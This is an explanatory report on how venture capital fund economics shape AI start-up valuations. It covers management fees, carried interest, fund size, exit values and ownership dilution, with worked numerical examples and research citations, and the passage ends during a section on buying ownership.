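# How venture capital incentives affect AI valuations

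## How venture funds, valuations and returns work

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares. Most of it passes through funds, whose managers invest on behalf of pension funds, university endowments and other large institutions. The start-up pays no interest on the money and never has to repay it. The investors profit if someone later buys their shares for more than they paid, which can happen years before the company makes a profit. So the price of an AI company usually reflects both the cash it may earn and the needs of the people who set the price. It is hard for anyone judging that price, such as a pension trustee or an employee who holds shares, to tell how much each contributes.

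NVCA (2026), the trade association of American venture investors, counted $515.8 billion of investment in US start-ups in the first nine months of 2026, about 44% more than in all of 2021, the previous record year. AI companies received 82.7% of it. NVCA also counted 992 active unicorns (private companies with a reported valuation of at least $1 billion), with a combined valuation of $5.7 trillion. Only 18 companies went public in the third quarter. According to PitchBook (2026), the data firm behind NVCA's figures, the market value of all venture-backed companies at the end of June exceeded the cumulative value of exits, even after the rocket company SpaceX went public, so most of the wealth is still an estimate.

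### One dollar through a fund

A venture fund is normally a limited partnership. The general partner, or manager, raises the fund and chooses which companies to invest in. The limited partners supply nearly all the money and have no say in those choices. CalPERS, a large California public pension fund, describes a limited partner as a passive investor whose job is to select and monitor managers.

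Suppose a pension fund promises one dollar to a new venture fund but doesn't hand it over yet. The promise is part of the venture fund's committed capital, the total that all limited partners have pledged. The manager calls in the money over the next three to five years as it finds companies to back. A fund's vintage is the year it began. CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019), a set of reporting rules for investment firms, allow firms to determine this year in more than one way, including by using the year of the first call for money. Vintage matters because a three-year-old fund has had little chance to sell its investments, so comparing it with a nine-year-old fund would be meaningless.

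Out of the dollar the manager takes a management fee, often about 2% of committed capital a year, whatever the results. If that rate held for ten years, fees would absorb 20 cents and the other 80 cents would buy shares. A real fund spreads the 80 cents over many start-ups, and a handful of them produce most of the return, but it is easier to follow the money into one. In year eight a larger company buys the start-up, or the start-up lists on the stock market, and the fund's shares fetch $2.40. That sale or listing is the exit. The pension fund first gets its dollar back. Of the remaining $1.40 the manager keeps 20%, or 28 cents, as carried interest, which is its share of the profits. The pension fund ends up with $2.12. (Which of the two payments matters more to a manager depends heavily on the size of the fund.)

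*Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021), a review of the academic research, describes funds with a fixed ten-year life and successful exits that usually come seven to ten years after the investment. A company that a fund invests in during year four may therefore not be ready for sale until year eleven or later, after the fund's ten years are up. Managers can often extend a fund by a few years, but they can't hold even a very good company until its earnings have repaid the investment, so they have to sell.

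Long before the exit, early-stage funds also depend on larger, later-stage funds to keep financing a start-up. Janeway and colleagues note that later-stage funds often take over the financing before the company generates any cash. An early investor therefore has to forecast what later investors will want to buy, which may be companies with good prospects of earning cash or whatever is in fashion. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether an early investor is forecasting a company's business prospects or what will be in fashion.

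Venture managers' pay can be only part of any explanation of AI prices, because some of the money start-ups receive comes from investors who buy shares directly, as a number of limited partners have begun to do. US venture funds raised $108.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, by NVCA's count, about a fifth of what start-ups received. Some of the gap is this direct investment, and some is money that funds raised in earlier years and are still drawing down.

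### What a funding round puts a price on

Start-ups raise money in rounds, selling new shares in each round at a price they negotiate with the buyers. If a company with 80 million existing shares sells 20 million new ones at $10 each, it raises $200 million. Its post-money valuation is $10 multiplied by all 100 million shares, or $1 billion, which makes it a unicorn. The new investors paid $200 million for a fifth of the company, and the valuation applies their share price to the other four fifths. The new shares are usually preferred shares, which have protections that ordinary shares lack, so the calculation prices different kinds of shares as if they were the same.

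The round also gives earlier investors a reason to change their marks, the values at which funds carry companies they have not sold. CFA Institute defines fair value as the amount an investment would fetch in an orderly sale between willing, independent parties. The firm must use the quoted price if the identical investment trades in an active market, and otherwise make its best estimate. An unlisted start-up has no quoted price, so the manager makes the estimate, and will probably want to use it to help raise another fund.

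Why would anyone value a company at $1 billion while it loses money? There is a perfectly respectable answer. A company is worth the cash it will hand to its owners in the future, less the cash they must put in first, with every sum converted to its worth today. A dollar in five years is worth less than a dollar now, both because the buyer could have invested today's dollar elsewhere and because the later one may never arrive. Suppose that a company will consume $100 million next year, break even for three years, yield $1 billion in year five and then close. A buyer who wants a return of 20% a year would reckon as follows:

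Year 1: −$100 million ÷ 1.20 = −$83 million  
Year 5: +$1,000 million ÷ 1.20⁵ = +$402 million

The company is worth about $319 million today, even though it will only burn money for the next year. That price isn't irrational, but all of the value comes from the second line, which is a forecast. Halving the forecast lowers the value to $118 million, while keeping it and accepting a 10% return raises the value to $530 million. Two honest people can therefore look at the same accounts and reach values that differ more than fourfold, and someone who benefits from a high price can choose assumptions just as freely.

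If a company is expected to generate a billion in cash in year five, a fund that sells its stake in year three gets only what the next buyer thinks that cash is worth. If the buyer values it carefully, the sale price will reflect the future cash, so even a manager who cares only about the exit price will still look for companies that can earn money. This is the main reason to think the arrangement may do little harm, but it doesn't hold when the buyer also plans to resell and bases its offer on what a later buyer might pay.

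### Five measures, and two meanings of "multiple"

Few investors publish a discounting sum like the one above. Instead they quote ratios, some about companies and some about funds.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation multiple | Company's value ÷ yearly revenue (or another stated measure) | $1 billion ÷ $50 million = 20 |
| Exit multiple | The same ratio, at the sale or listing | $1.2 billion ÷ $150 million = 8 |
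| TVPI (total value to paid-in capital) | (Amount the fund has paid out + estimated value of what it still holds) ÷ amount investors paid in | ($0.30 + $1.50) ÷ $1 = 1.8 |
| DPI (distributions to paid-in capital) | Amount the fund has paid out ÷ amount investors paid in | $0.30 ÷ $1 = 0.3 |
| Free cash flow | Cash from operations − spending on long-lived equipment and buildings | −$40 million − $60 million = −$100 million |

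The first two examples could be the same company a few years apart. Its revenue has tripled, but its price has risen by only a fifth, a poor return, because buyers who once paid 20 times revenue now pay 8. An investor who assumed the multiple would stay at 20 would have expected a price of $3 billion. The multiple also depends on how revenue is measured. AI companies often quote run-rate revenue, which is a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. For a fast-growing company, this gives a much lower multiple than the last twelve months' sales would.

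The TVPI and DPI in the table belong to a single fund partway through its life. Its investors have received 30 cents for each dollar they paid in, and the other $1.50 is the manager's estimate of what the remaining holdings are worth. DPI is the more reliable of the two measures, but it can include more than cash that investors get to keep. Under CFA Institute's definitions, a distribution can be stock, or money that the manager has the right to call back. A DPI above 1.0 means that investors have received more than they put in, and mature funds often aim for 1.5 or higher, according to *Distributions to paid-in capital (DPI) in private equity and venture capital*, a guide from Carta, which sells software to fund managers. The guide sensibly advises judging DPI against the fund's vintage, since a DPI of 0.3 is unremarkable in a four-year-old fund but alarming in a twelve-year-old one.

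Free cash flow has no official definition, though it sounds like the most solid of the five. Deloitte's *4.11 Presentation of Free Cash Flow*, part of the accounting firm's guidance for companies, reproduces a 2016 answer from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies that file with the commission may report the figure, but they must explain how they calculated it and reconcile it with their formal accounts. They also should not imply that they are free to spend all of the money, since many have debt payments that the calculation leaves out. For AI companies, the deduction for equipment and buildings is the important part, because a company that builds its own data centres can generate healthy cash from operations and still consume billions.

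Investors use the word "multiple" for both price divided by revenue, as in the first two rows of the table, and money returned divided by money paid in. "Ten times" can therefore describe a high price or an excellent return. Carta's *Total value to paid-in capital (TVPI) in private equity and venture capital* lists TVPI, DPI and the multiple on invested capital as versions of the second kind. In the earlier example of a dollar passing through a fund, the 80 cents that reached the start-up came back as $2.40, a multiple of 3 on invested capital, while the pension fund's DPI was 2.12. A manager could truthfully quote the 3, so investors need to ask which amounts were used to calculate a multiple.

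### What "hype cycle" means

In this report, a hype cycle is a rise in investment and valuations around a technology beyond what investors could reasonably expect to get back in cash, followed by a fall. The research firm Gartner uses the phrase differently, for a curve of public expectations. A hype cycle can happen even when the technology works very well, because investors can still overpay for nearly every company that sells it.

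A crowd of similar start-ups, most of which then fail, is weak evidence of a hype cycle. Janeway and colleagues point to studies of 46 new products, among them automobiles, lasers and penicillin, that reached the market well before a formal venture capital industry existed. In these markets, a shakeout repeatedly followed a rush of new firms. One standard explanation is that nobody knows at first what customers want, so firms try different versions until one design wins and the makers of the others leave. This process doesn't depend on foolish investors or on any particular kind of investor.

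Even a crash in prices does not prove that there was a hype cycle. The review describes a model by the economists Pástor and Veronesi in which rational investors bid up a new technology's shares on good news about its future cash flows. When the whole economy later starts to adopt the technology, its risks spread across the economy too. Investors can no longer avoid those risks by diversifying, so prices drop. The price chart looks like a bubble, but this is not a hype cycle by the definition above, because at each moment the price matched what investors could reasonably expect.

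Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found in 2013, in work that the review summarises, that start-ups funded in booms were more likely to fail than others. Those that survived were more likely to reach the highest stock market values and to be among the most inventive, as measured by patents. The pattern held when the researchers allowed for differences between venture firms, so weaker investors entering at the peak do not fully explain it. Easy money may make investors careless or more willing to fund unusual ideas, and Janeway and colleagues allow that both can happen at once. A fund full of boom-time companies could hold several failures and one very large success, and whether that is a good result for a limited partner depends on the price the manager paid for all of them.

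Someone judging an AI valuation can first look at how the fund manager who set it earns money and what exits a fund of that size needs. They can then ask whether an inflow of money pushed up the price and what the headline valuation measures. Finally, they can check how much cash the fund has paid out and how much the company generates.

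## Working out what the fund manager is paid for

A venture manager earns money from the management fee on the current fund, carried interest on its profits, and the fees and carried interest on the next fund. The management fee is close to certain once investors have signed, while any carried interest can take a decade to arrive. The next fund depends on whether investors sign up again, and managers usually ask them long before the current fund has finished. You can roughly estimate all three from a fund's size and main terms, which shows how much the manager gains from investing well and how much from having a larger fund.

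### Two funds on identical terms

Suppose two funds each charge 2% of committed capital a year for ten years, plus 20% carried interest. One raises $100 million and eventually sells its companies for $300 million. The other raises $1 billion and sells its companies for $1.3 billion. In both funds, the limited partners get their whole commitment back before the manager takes any carried interest.

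| | $100 million fund | $1 billion fund |
|---|---|---|
| Fees over ten years | $20 million | $200 million |
| Left to invest | $80 million | $800 million |
| Proceeds from selling companies | $300 million | $1,300 million |
| Profit above committed capital | $200 million | $300 million |
| Carried interest (20% of profit) | $40 million | $60 million |
| Manager's total pay | $60 million | $260 million |
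| Limited partners receive | $260 million | $1,240 million |
| Limited partners' net multiple | 2.6 | 1.24 |

The manager of the $1 billion fund earns more than four times as much as the manager of the $100 million fund, although its investors did far worse. If investors had paid in everything at the start and got everything back after ten years, they would have earned about 2% a year in the larger fund and 10% in the smaller one. Fees make up 77% of the manager's pay in the larger fund and a third in the smaller one. Even the carried interest is higher in the larger fund, because a lower return on much more money can still produce a larger profit. *The Trillion Dollar Bonus of Private Capital Fund Managers* (Phalippou, 2025) found that, across private funds of all kinds, the carried interest a manager earns rises with the amount it manages as well as with performance.

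These particular terms have a curious property. Ten years of fees come to 20% of the fund's size (F), and carried interest is 20% of any proceeds (P) above that size. For a fund that at least breaks even, the manager's pay is therefore

0.20 × F + 0.20 × (P − F) = 0.20 × P

The manager gets a fifth of the proceeds, regardless of how much of the investors' money it took to produce them. The $100 million fund would also have to bring in $1.3 billion, thirteen times its size, to pay its manager $260 million. The manager keeps the fees even if the fund loses money, so the size of the fund sets the manager's minimum pay.

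Suppose the two funds are alternatives for the same manager, who could stop at $100 million or raise another $900 million and invest it less well. The extra $900 million produces another $1 billion in proceeds. Limited partners get $980 million of that, a return of less than 1% a year over the decade, while the manager's pay rises by $200 million. A manager can therefore gain from growing a fund well past the size at which growth stops benefiting investors.

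The venture firm Santé, quoted in Axios' *Smaller venture funds continue to outperform the largest ones* (2023), made the same argument, saying that the fees alone on a $1 billion fund are worth more than the fees and carried interest together on a $200 million fund that returns four times its money. Before any discounting, the formula gives $200 million in fees for the larger fund and a fifth of $800 million, or $160 million, in fees and carried interest for the smaller one. Santé said investors accept this because very large venture funds are too new to have much of a record, big institutions need to place big sums, and many investors misunderstand where venture returns come from. Another venture investor told Axios that "brands don't really die". The need to place big sums is a real constraint, and the $1 billion fund did make its investors $240 million, against $160 million in the smaller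 one.

The example leaves out step-downs, the fee reductions that many funds make after the first few years. In *Do Private Equity Managers Earn Their Fees?*, Robinson and Sensoy (2012) used one large investor's internal accounts to study 837 funds that began between 1984 and 2009. Of these, 295 were venture funds and the rest were buyout funds, which buy control of established companies. In 61% of the venture funds, the fee percentage or the amount it was charged on changed at some point, almost always downwards. But venture funds also tended to start above 2%, with a median of 2.5%, and expected fees over the life of the fund averaged 20.4% of committed capital. So the example's 20% is about right, though investors would pay more of it in the early years.

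The fee also has to cover salaries and rent, and a $1 billion fund needs a larger team, so the $200 million isn't all profit for the partners. But the fund doesn't need ten times as many partners. Metrick and Yasuda (2010), in *The Economics of Private Equity Funds*, found that larger funds have fewer partners for each dollar they manage, particularly among buyout funds, so fee income per partner rises with size. Funds also have their own operating expenses, which take up a larger share of small funds. *Fund Economics Report 2025* (Shad and Dowd, 2025) draws on some 2,000 funds that use Carta's software. In that data, the median venture fund of $1 million to $10 million spends 3.4% of its size on operating expenses in its first five years, compared with 1% for the median fund above $100 million.

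### Certain pay and uncertain pay

The table also assumes the proceeds are known, but no manager knows them when raising a fund. Expected carried interest is an average over good and bad outcomes. If the $1 billion fund has an even chance of bringing in $1.3 billion or $900 million, its expected carried interest is $30 million, half the figure in the table. The fees are still $200 million, or 87% of expected pay.

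In the bad outcome, the limited partners lose $100 million, while the manager only misses out on carried interest. This gives the manager a reason to take risks. A fund certain to bring in $1.1 billion would pay only $20 million of carried interest, but a fund with an even chance of bringing in $900 million or $1.3 billion, which has the same average, would pay an expected $30 million. Venture capital investors want managers to take some risk, since a few big successes produce most of the return. But this incentive also means that a manager can rationally pay a price for a speculative company that a limited partner, who shares in the losses, would refuse.

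Investors with several managers face this asymmetry across their whole portfolio, because one manager's losses don't reduce what another charges. In Phalippou's example, an investor puts $25 into funds that lose everything and $75 into funds that double. The successful managers take $15 in carried interest, which equals 43% of the $35 profit the investor is left with. Such cases are rare in practice. Carried interest came to about 20% of investors' profits in venture funds, close to the contractual rate, and only 2.4% of the investors in Phalippou's data paid more than a quarter of their profits or paid carried interest despite an overall loss.

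Metrick and Yasuda used the contracts of 238 venture and buyout funds to simulate many possible outcomes for each fund. About two thirds of the revenue that managers could expect from a fund came from payments that do not depend on performance. *Pay for Performance from Future Fund Flows*, by Chung, Sensoy and colleagues (2010), reuses these simulations, in which the median venture manager can expect revenue with a present value of about 23% of the fund's size, compared with 18% for buyouts. Using separate data, Robinson and Sensoy put the present value of a venture fund's lifetime fees at 16% of its size. That is about 70% of the 23%, which is roughly consistent with Metrick and Yasuda's two thirds.

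Phalippou estimates that 64% to 70% of venture funds raised between 2000 and 2019 had earned carried interest by the end of 2024. Robinson and Sensoy found that only 42% of the venture funds in their older data had paid out enough to reach the point where carried interest normally begins. The studies cover different periods, and some of the later funds in Robinson and Sensoy's data had not had time to reach that point. Phalippou also counts carried interest that managers would be owed if they sold their remaining companies at the stated values, so part of the higher figure rests on estimates.

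Metrick and Yasuda also found that venture capital scales less well than buyouts. A buyout manager who is good at improving a $100 million company can try to use the same skills on a $1 billion company. A venture investor who is good at picking and advising very young companies can't usefully give each of them ten times as much money, and doesn't have time to advise ten times as many. The AI companies of 2026 can absorb billions, so the limit on how much money a start-up can use is probably higher than it was. But a manager who moves up to these larger investments is doing a different job from the one that built its record.

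### What the next fund adds

Managers raise a new fund before the previous one ends. In Chung and colleagues' data, which run to 2009, 80% of 851 venture funds had a successor, raised 3.3 years later on average. A manager that raises a ten-year fund every three years or so collects fees from about three funds at once. The successors were also larger, by 43% at the median and 79% on average.

At the median growth rate, the $100 million fund would be followed by a $143 million fund, which would pay $28.6 million in fees at 2% a year for ten years. With an 80% chance of raising that next fund, the manager's expected fees from it are about $23 million. That is more than the fees on the current fund, even without counting carried interest or any later funds.

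Chung and colleagues estimated how much of this future income depends on doing well now. In their model, nobody knows at first how able a manager is, so investors revise their opinion after each fund, then decide whether to back the next one and with how much. They measured how much a fund's return affected the chance of raising another fund and the size of that fund. They then multiplied this effect by the expected pay per dollar of fund, added up the results for three to five future funds and discounted the total at 5% a year.

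For each extra dollar that a manager's first venture fund returns to limited partners, the manager earns 25 cents in carried interest, a fifth of the $1.25 the fund must earn to deliver that dollar. The manager also gains 10 to 13 cents in expected income from later funds. After discounting, the incentive from future funds is 0.48 to 0.61 times the incentive from carried interest, depending on how many more funds the manager might run. For a first buyout fund, it is 1.45 to 3.02 times, because successful buyout managers can raise so much more for their next fund.

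The venture effect also fades quickly. Assuming five future funds, it falls from 0.61 of the carried-interest incentive in the first fund to 0.44 in the second and 0.18 in the third, and is close to zero by the fourth. By then investors have largely made up their minds about the manager. The next fund may still be worth a lot to an established manager, but its size depends very little on the current fund's result.

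Chung and colleagues conclude that the two-thirds figure makes managers' pay look less sensitive to performance than it is. This correction is fair for new managers, but it applies much less to the old and famous venture firms, whose pay is probably closer to the $1 billion column in the table.

The hope of raising a larger next fund does not always lead to better investing. Chung and colleagues point to earlier work by the economist Paul Gompers, who found that young venture firms tended to take companies public too early so that they would have a success to show investors. Gompers called this grandstanding. Managers typically raise money again after about three years, when few of their companies are ready for sale, so they also have a reason to keep the reported values of their holdings high at that time.

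### Whether investors lose by paying more

If managers can get rich on fees, we might expect the funds that charge the most to perform worst. Robinson and Sensoy tested this and found evidence for and against it.

Robinson and Sensoy found that pay rises when money is plentiful. In years when venture funds as a group raised more, the present value of each fund's lifetime fees was a higher percentage of its size, and more of the fees came early. Their coefficients for venture funds imply that when the total raised doubles, fees rise by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of fund size, on an average of 16%. They describe the increase as 41% or more, but their regressions measure fees in percentage points of fund size. Most of the extra pay in a boom comes from funds getting bigger. If a fund doubles from $100 million to $200 million, the present value of its fees goes from about $16 million to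 nearly $33 million, and less than $1 million of the increase is due to the higher percentage.

Adjusted for fund size, the carried-interest rate did not vary with the fundraising cycle. Returns tend to be lower after fundraising booms, so the same rate then earns managers less. A boom therefore shifts managers' pay towards the fixed management fee when investors have the most reason to want them to invest carefully.

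Robinson and Sensoy's second finding is more favorable to managers. Funds with higher fees did no worse against the stock market than others of the same vintage, even after all fees and carried interest. This was also true of high-fee funds that were large or raised in booms. The basic measure divides a fund's payouts by the money investors paid in, after adjusting both for the return on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A result of 1.0 matches the index, and 1.2 means investors ended up with 20% more. They infer that managers with higher fees earned enough extra, before fees, to cover what they charged. By contrast, studies of mutual funds, where most investors are ordinary savers, find that higher fees go with worse results.

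On this reading, skilled managers are scarce and keep most of the benefit of their skill, while limited partners get a normal return. Large institutions that lock up their money for a decade have good reason to check a manager's terms before signing. If they check carefully, high pay mostly concerns the manager and its investors and needn't distort prices.

The evidence for venture funds is less precise than that conclusion suggests, however. An extra percentage point of fund size in fees, with nothing in return, would lower the measure by only about 0.01. The estimate for venture funds was an increase of 0.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04 either way, so the data are consistent with managers earning their fees, but can't rule out that some don't. The data are also weak evidence about very large funds. Robinson and Sensoy found no reliable sign that larger funds did worse, which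 counts against the assumption in the two-fund example, but the average venture fund in their sample had only $208 million. Comparing funds within one vintage also can't show whether they all overpaid for companies.

Among venture funds that had finished, those with higher rates of carried interest did worse when Robinson and Sensoy compared them with the technology-heavy Nasdaq index or a riskier version of the S&P 500. A fund charging 25% instead of 20% would have scored 0.2 to 0.25 lower, a large gap. Rates had no clear relationship with performance against the ordinary S&P 500 in the whole sample, but among funds raised in booms, those with high rates did worse on every measure. The pattern was also stronger in large funds. Only about one venture fund in ten charged more than 20%, so the finding rests on roughly 30 funds. Many investors regard a high rate as harmless, or even as a good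 sign, because the manager gets carried interest only on profits. Despite the small sample, the finding suggests that investors sometimes pay for a reputation that the next fund doesn't live up to.

Phalippou, using newer data on private funds of all kinds, found that managers who had earned more carried interest did better later, and that past carried interest predicted later performance better than past returns did. This doesn't contradict the result for high-carry funds, because the amount of carried interest a manager has earned is evidence of past profits, and a good manager can still charge too high a rate.

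### What investors can negotiate, and what it does

Investors and fund managers can negotiate the terms before a fund starts, but rarely afterwards. Shad and Dowd report that the median venture fund in every recent vintage charges a 2% fee while it is making investments and 20% carried interest. Axios' *Pro Rata* noted that the lowest quartile of fees dropped to 1.5% in 2021, a boom year, although fees had tended to rise in earlier booms. Carta's *Five ways that fund economics differ between large and small VC funds* reports that among funds between $1 million and $10 million, carried interest is 15% for the bottom tenth and 25% for the top tenth.

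Larger funds don't seem to charge a lower percentage fee at the start. According to Carta's *Small VC Fund Management Fees Are Often Well Above 2 Percent*, the typical fee is 2% for funds under $100 million and 2.5% for funds of $100 million or more. In Robinson and Sensoy's older data, larger funds charged a smaller percentage over their whole lives. Carta's figures cover only the investing years, so later fee reductions may account for some of the difference.

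The fee base, the amount to which the percentage applies, matters as much as the percentage. Of the venture funds in Robinson and Sensoy's data, 94% initially charged the fee on committed capital, the amount investors had promised. This rewards managers for raising a large fund but not for investing it quickly, because the fee is the same whether or not the money has been invested. Some managers do invest slowly. Shad and Dowd found that the median 2022 fund had invested 67% of its capital after nearly four years, compared with around 80% for most other recent vintages. If the fee applied only to invested money, investors would stop paying fees on uninvested commitments, but managers would earn more by investing sooner and by paying more for each company. A few funds charge the fee on the estimated value of their holdings, which gives managers a reason to estimate high.

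A step-down can lower the fee percentage or change the base it applies to. Lowering the percentage is simpler, and just over half of the venture funds in Robinson and Sensoy's data did it. It saves investors money without giving the manager a reason to keep or sell any particular company. But it also shrinks the manager's income from the old fund, and raising a new fund is the obvious way to replace that income.

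Funds that change their fee base usually switch, after four or five years, from committed capital to the cost of the companies they still own. Investors then stop paying fees on companies the fund has sold. Suppose a company cost the fund $50 million and is now worth $5 million. Selling it would give investors $5 million but end a fee of $1 million a year. If the fund is unlikely to earn carried interest, the manager earns more by keeping the company. Robinson and Sensoy found that funds that switched in this way did pay investors later in the fund's life than other funds. Buyout funds accounted for most of the effect. Only 14% of venture funds changed their fee base, and these also tended to pay out later, but the tendency was generally too weak to distinguish from chance.

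A hurdle is a minimum yearly return investors must receive before the manager takes carried interest. It is usually 8% in buyout funds. American early-stage venture funds have mostly done without one. Phalippou found that their median hurdle was zero in the 2000s and 0.5% in the 2010s, although more general American venture funds moved from zero to 8%.

If both funds in the example had an 8% hurdle, and all the money went in at the start and came back after eight years, investors in the $1 billion fund would have to receive $1.85 billion before the manager earned any carried interest. They receive less, so the manager loses its $60 million of carried interest but keeps its $200 million of fees. Investors in the $100 million fund would have to receive $185 million, and they do. Most contracts then let the manager catch up by taking all further proceeds until it has 20% of the profit so far,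 so this manager still gets its full $40 million. With a catch-up, the hurdle takes carried interest only from funds that perform poorly. But a manager just short of the hurdle has a reason to gamble, because it would earn carried interest if the bet succeeded and lose little if it failed. A manager far below the hurdle is working only for its fees and the chance to raise another fund.

Even the basic rule that investors get their capital back first can affect when companies are sold. Once the fund has repaid that capital, the manager immediately keeps 20 cents of every further dollar, and may prefer to sell right away than risk a fall in price. Robinson and Sensoy found that in the quarter when venture funds crossed this threshold, payouts were higher than in the four quarters before by 63% of the fund's size. Part of that jump is arithmetic, because a very large payout is what takes a fund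 across the threshold. Payouts over the following year are better evidence, because they stayed above their earlier quarterly level by about 7% of fund size and then dropped below it. Robinson and Sensoy argue that market conditions can't explain the pattern, because good selling opportunities have no reason to arrive just when a particular fund reaches its threshold. That seems too strong, since a good market helps a fund reach it. They also couldn't observe what the companies would have sold for later, so the cost to investors, if any, is unknown.

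Investors can also ask the manager to put its own money into the fund. The median stake in venture is 1.7% of the fund, according to Shad and Dowd, and 1.5% in funds above $250 million. For a $1 billion fund that would be $15 million, so a manager collecting $200 million in fees could lose the entire stake and still come out far ahead. A much larger stake would give the manager more to lose, but it could also make the manager too cautious for a business that depends on a few risky successes. Robinson and Sensoy found no sign that venture funds with stakes below 1% did worse than others, and buyout funds with such small stakes did better. They argue that this is because the best managers can insist on investing their savings more widely.

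## Working back from fund size to the exits it needs

A fund's size also determines how valuable its companies must become before investors get the return they hoped for. Anyone who knows the size can estimate that value with a single division:

Total exit value needed = proceeds needed ÷ share of each company the fund still owns at exit

A $1 billion fund that wants to return three times its investors' money must pay them $3 billion, of which $2 billion is profit. The manager keeps 20% of all profit, so the investors' $2 billion is the other 80%, and total profit must be $2.5 billion. Including the original $1 billion, the fund needs proceeds of $3.5 billion. If it still owns 10% of each company when it sells its stake, the companies must be worth a combined $35 billion.

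The table repeats the calculation for a hypothetical $100 million fund and for a real fund that the American venture firm Thrive Capital closed in February 2026. The real fund exceeds $10 billion, according to Thrive Capital's *Thrive X* (2026).

| Fund | Proceeds needed to return three times | Exits needed at 20% ownership | At 10% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $350 million | $1.75 billion | $3.5 billion | $7 billion |
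| $1 billion | $3.5 billion | $17.5 billion | $35 billion | $70 billion |
| Thrive X, $10 billion | $35 billion | $175 billion | $350 billion | $700 billion |

Three times investors' money is a normal target. *Bringing ownership in* (Peters, 2026), a London School of Economics study, cites a survey of 681 venture firms that promised investors an average of 3.5 times their money. Firms that invest in older companies promised 2.8 times. $9 billion of Thrive X is for such growth-stage investments. Even if that part aimed only to double investors' money, it would need about $20 billion in proceeds. Growth funds often own very small stakes in very large companies, and at 2% ownership, $20 billion in proceeds would take $1 trillion of exits.

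The ownership figure in the formula is the stake at exit, which is usually smaller than the stake the fund bought. Each later round creates new shares, and unless the fund buys some of them its percentage shrinks. Peters reports that in the United States in 2017, the median round sold 23.5% of the company at series B, 16.7% at series C and 12.5% after that (the letters mark successive rounds). A fund that bought 20% at series A and then sat out one round of each kind would end up with

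20% × 0.765 × 0.833 × 0.875 = 11%

So 10% is a fair guess for the stake of an early investor that doesn't buy more shares. To keep its 20%, the fund would have to invest more in each new round, usually at a higher price.

Adding up the exits that different funds need would overstate the total, because several funds can own parts of the same company. For the industry as a whole, the relevant share is what all venture funds own together. If that share is half, the $108.5 billion that American funds raised in the first nine months of 2026 would need about $760 billion of exits to return three times. The full-year record before 2026 was $862 billion, in 2021, according to the PitchBook note *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (Stanford, 2025). The industry would need exits close to that record for every year in which it raised this much.

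Exits of the necessary size now exist. The venture firm JSV, whose smaller funds compete with the largest ones for investors' money, did a similar calculation when OpenAI was valued at $157 billion. It found that a firm with $10 billion of commitments would need $220 billion of exits just for its carried interest to match its fees. At the time, JSV noted, no American venture-backed company had ever listed or been acquired for more than $100 billion. SpaceX has since gone public at $1.7 trillion, according to GamesBeat's *SpaceX drives VC exits and IPO value to all-time record* (2026). A 2% stake at that price would be worth $34 billion, nearly everything a fund the size of Thrive X needs. However, the listing was 17 times the size of the next largest by an American venture-backed technology company, so a fund without a stake in SpaceX had no comparable exit.

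### What a large fund has to look for

The total usually comes from a few companies. According to Stanford, around 80% of venture investments return no more than their cost, and under 5% return twenty times their cost or more. Peters cites data from Horsley Bridge, a long-standing investor in American venture funds, in which 4.5% of the dollars invested produced roughly 60% of the returns.

The $1 billion fund has $800 million after fees, enough to put $32 million into each of 25 companies. If its returns follow that pattern, 20 of the companies might return half their cost on average, or $320 million in all, and four might return five times their cost, or another $640 million. The last company would then have to bring in $2.54 billion. If the fund held a 10% stake, that company would have to be worth about $25 billion. Under the same pattern, the $100 million fund would need a $2.5 billion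 company and the $10 billion fund would need a $254 billion one.

Nobody knows which of the 25 will be the winner, so the manager has to consider whether each could conceivably be worth $25 billion. A software company that will almost certainly sell for $300 million fails this test. The sale would make its founders rich, but a 10% stake would bring the fund $30 million, slightly less than it put in. The fund could invest less at a lower price, but the company would still take up a partner's time. For the $100 million fund, which invests about $3 million at a time, $30 million would be an excellent return.

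The manager's needs also affect what happens after the investment. Suppose this company is offered $300 million, and turning it down would give it a 5% chance of becoming worth $6 billion and a 95% chance of failing, which has the same average outcome. The sale would bring the $1 billion fund less than 1% of the proceeds it needs, while the gamble would bring 17% if it succeeded. A founder who owns 20% must choose between a certain $60 million and a 95% chance of nothing, and has no other companies to make up for a failure.

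Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that venture investors use an implicit bargain to persuade reluctant founders to pursue high-risk strategies. In return, founders can sell some shares early if the company grows, keep their jobs if it struggles, and have a soft landing if it fails. People outside the bargain, such as employees, bear some of the risk without being paid for it.

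Refusing a modest offer doesn't harm limited partners when the gamble is worth the same on average, because a pension fund with stakes in hundreds of start-ups can ignore the risk in any one of them. Refusing every such offer may also be how the occasional enormous company survives. When start-ups do fail, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure* (2025) notes that soft landings free people and money for other start-ups. Limited partners lose when the gamble is worth less than the offer. If the chance of reaching $6 billion were 3%, the gamble would be worth $180 million on average, so refusing $300 million would lose an average of $120 million. A manager whose fund will earn no carried interest without a huge success might refuse anyway.

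Most funds miss the target whatever their size. Fortune's *Does VC fund size matter?* (2012) reports that 3.2% of funds larger than $500 million raised between 1980 and 2005 had returned more than three times investors' money, compared with 11.8% of smaller funds. The article, which the large-fund manager NEA also posted on its blog, accepts that tripling $200 million is easier than tripling $2 billion but questions whether this is the right comparison. The objection is reasonable, since small funds' returns also vary more, and an investor who picks a small fund at random has a nearly nine in ten chance of missing the target. More recent data in Carta's *In recent vintages, $1M-$10M VC funds tend to outperform $100M+ funds* also favour small funds, but not in the newest vintages, where many funds of every size are still worth less than investors paid in.

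The relationship between fund size and valuation may not be linear. In *Fund size, limited attention and valuation of venture capital backed firms*, Cumming and Dai (2011) found that both the smallest and the largest funds paid higher valuations than medium-sized funds, which were the most likely to exit successfully. They connect these results with managers' attention, since valuations were higher where managers had less of it to give each company. The findings predate today's largest funds, so they support the idea that a fund can outgrow its manager's attention but don't show at what size this happens today.

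### Buying ownership

A fund that finds a possible $25 billion company also needs to own enough of it. Peters interviewed 19 early-stage investors in London in 2021 about how they settled on a price. They said they started with the amount the start-up wanted to raise and the share they wanted to own, typically 10% to 15% for funds that invest in the very first rounds and 20% at series A. Those two numbers determine the valuation. If a company wants to raise £5 million and the fund wants 20% in return, the company is valued at £25 million.

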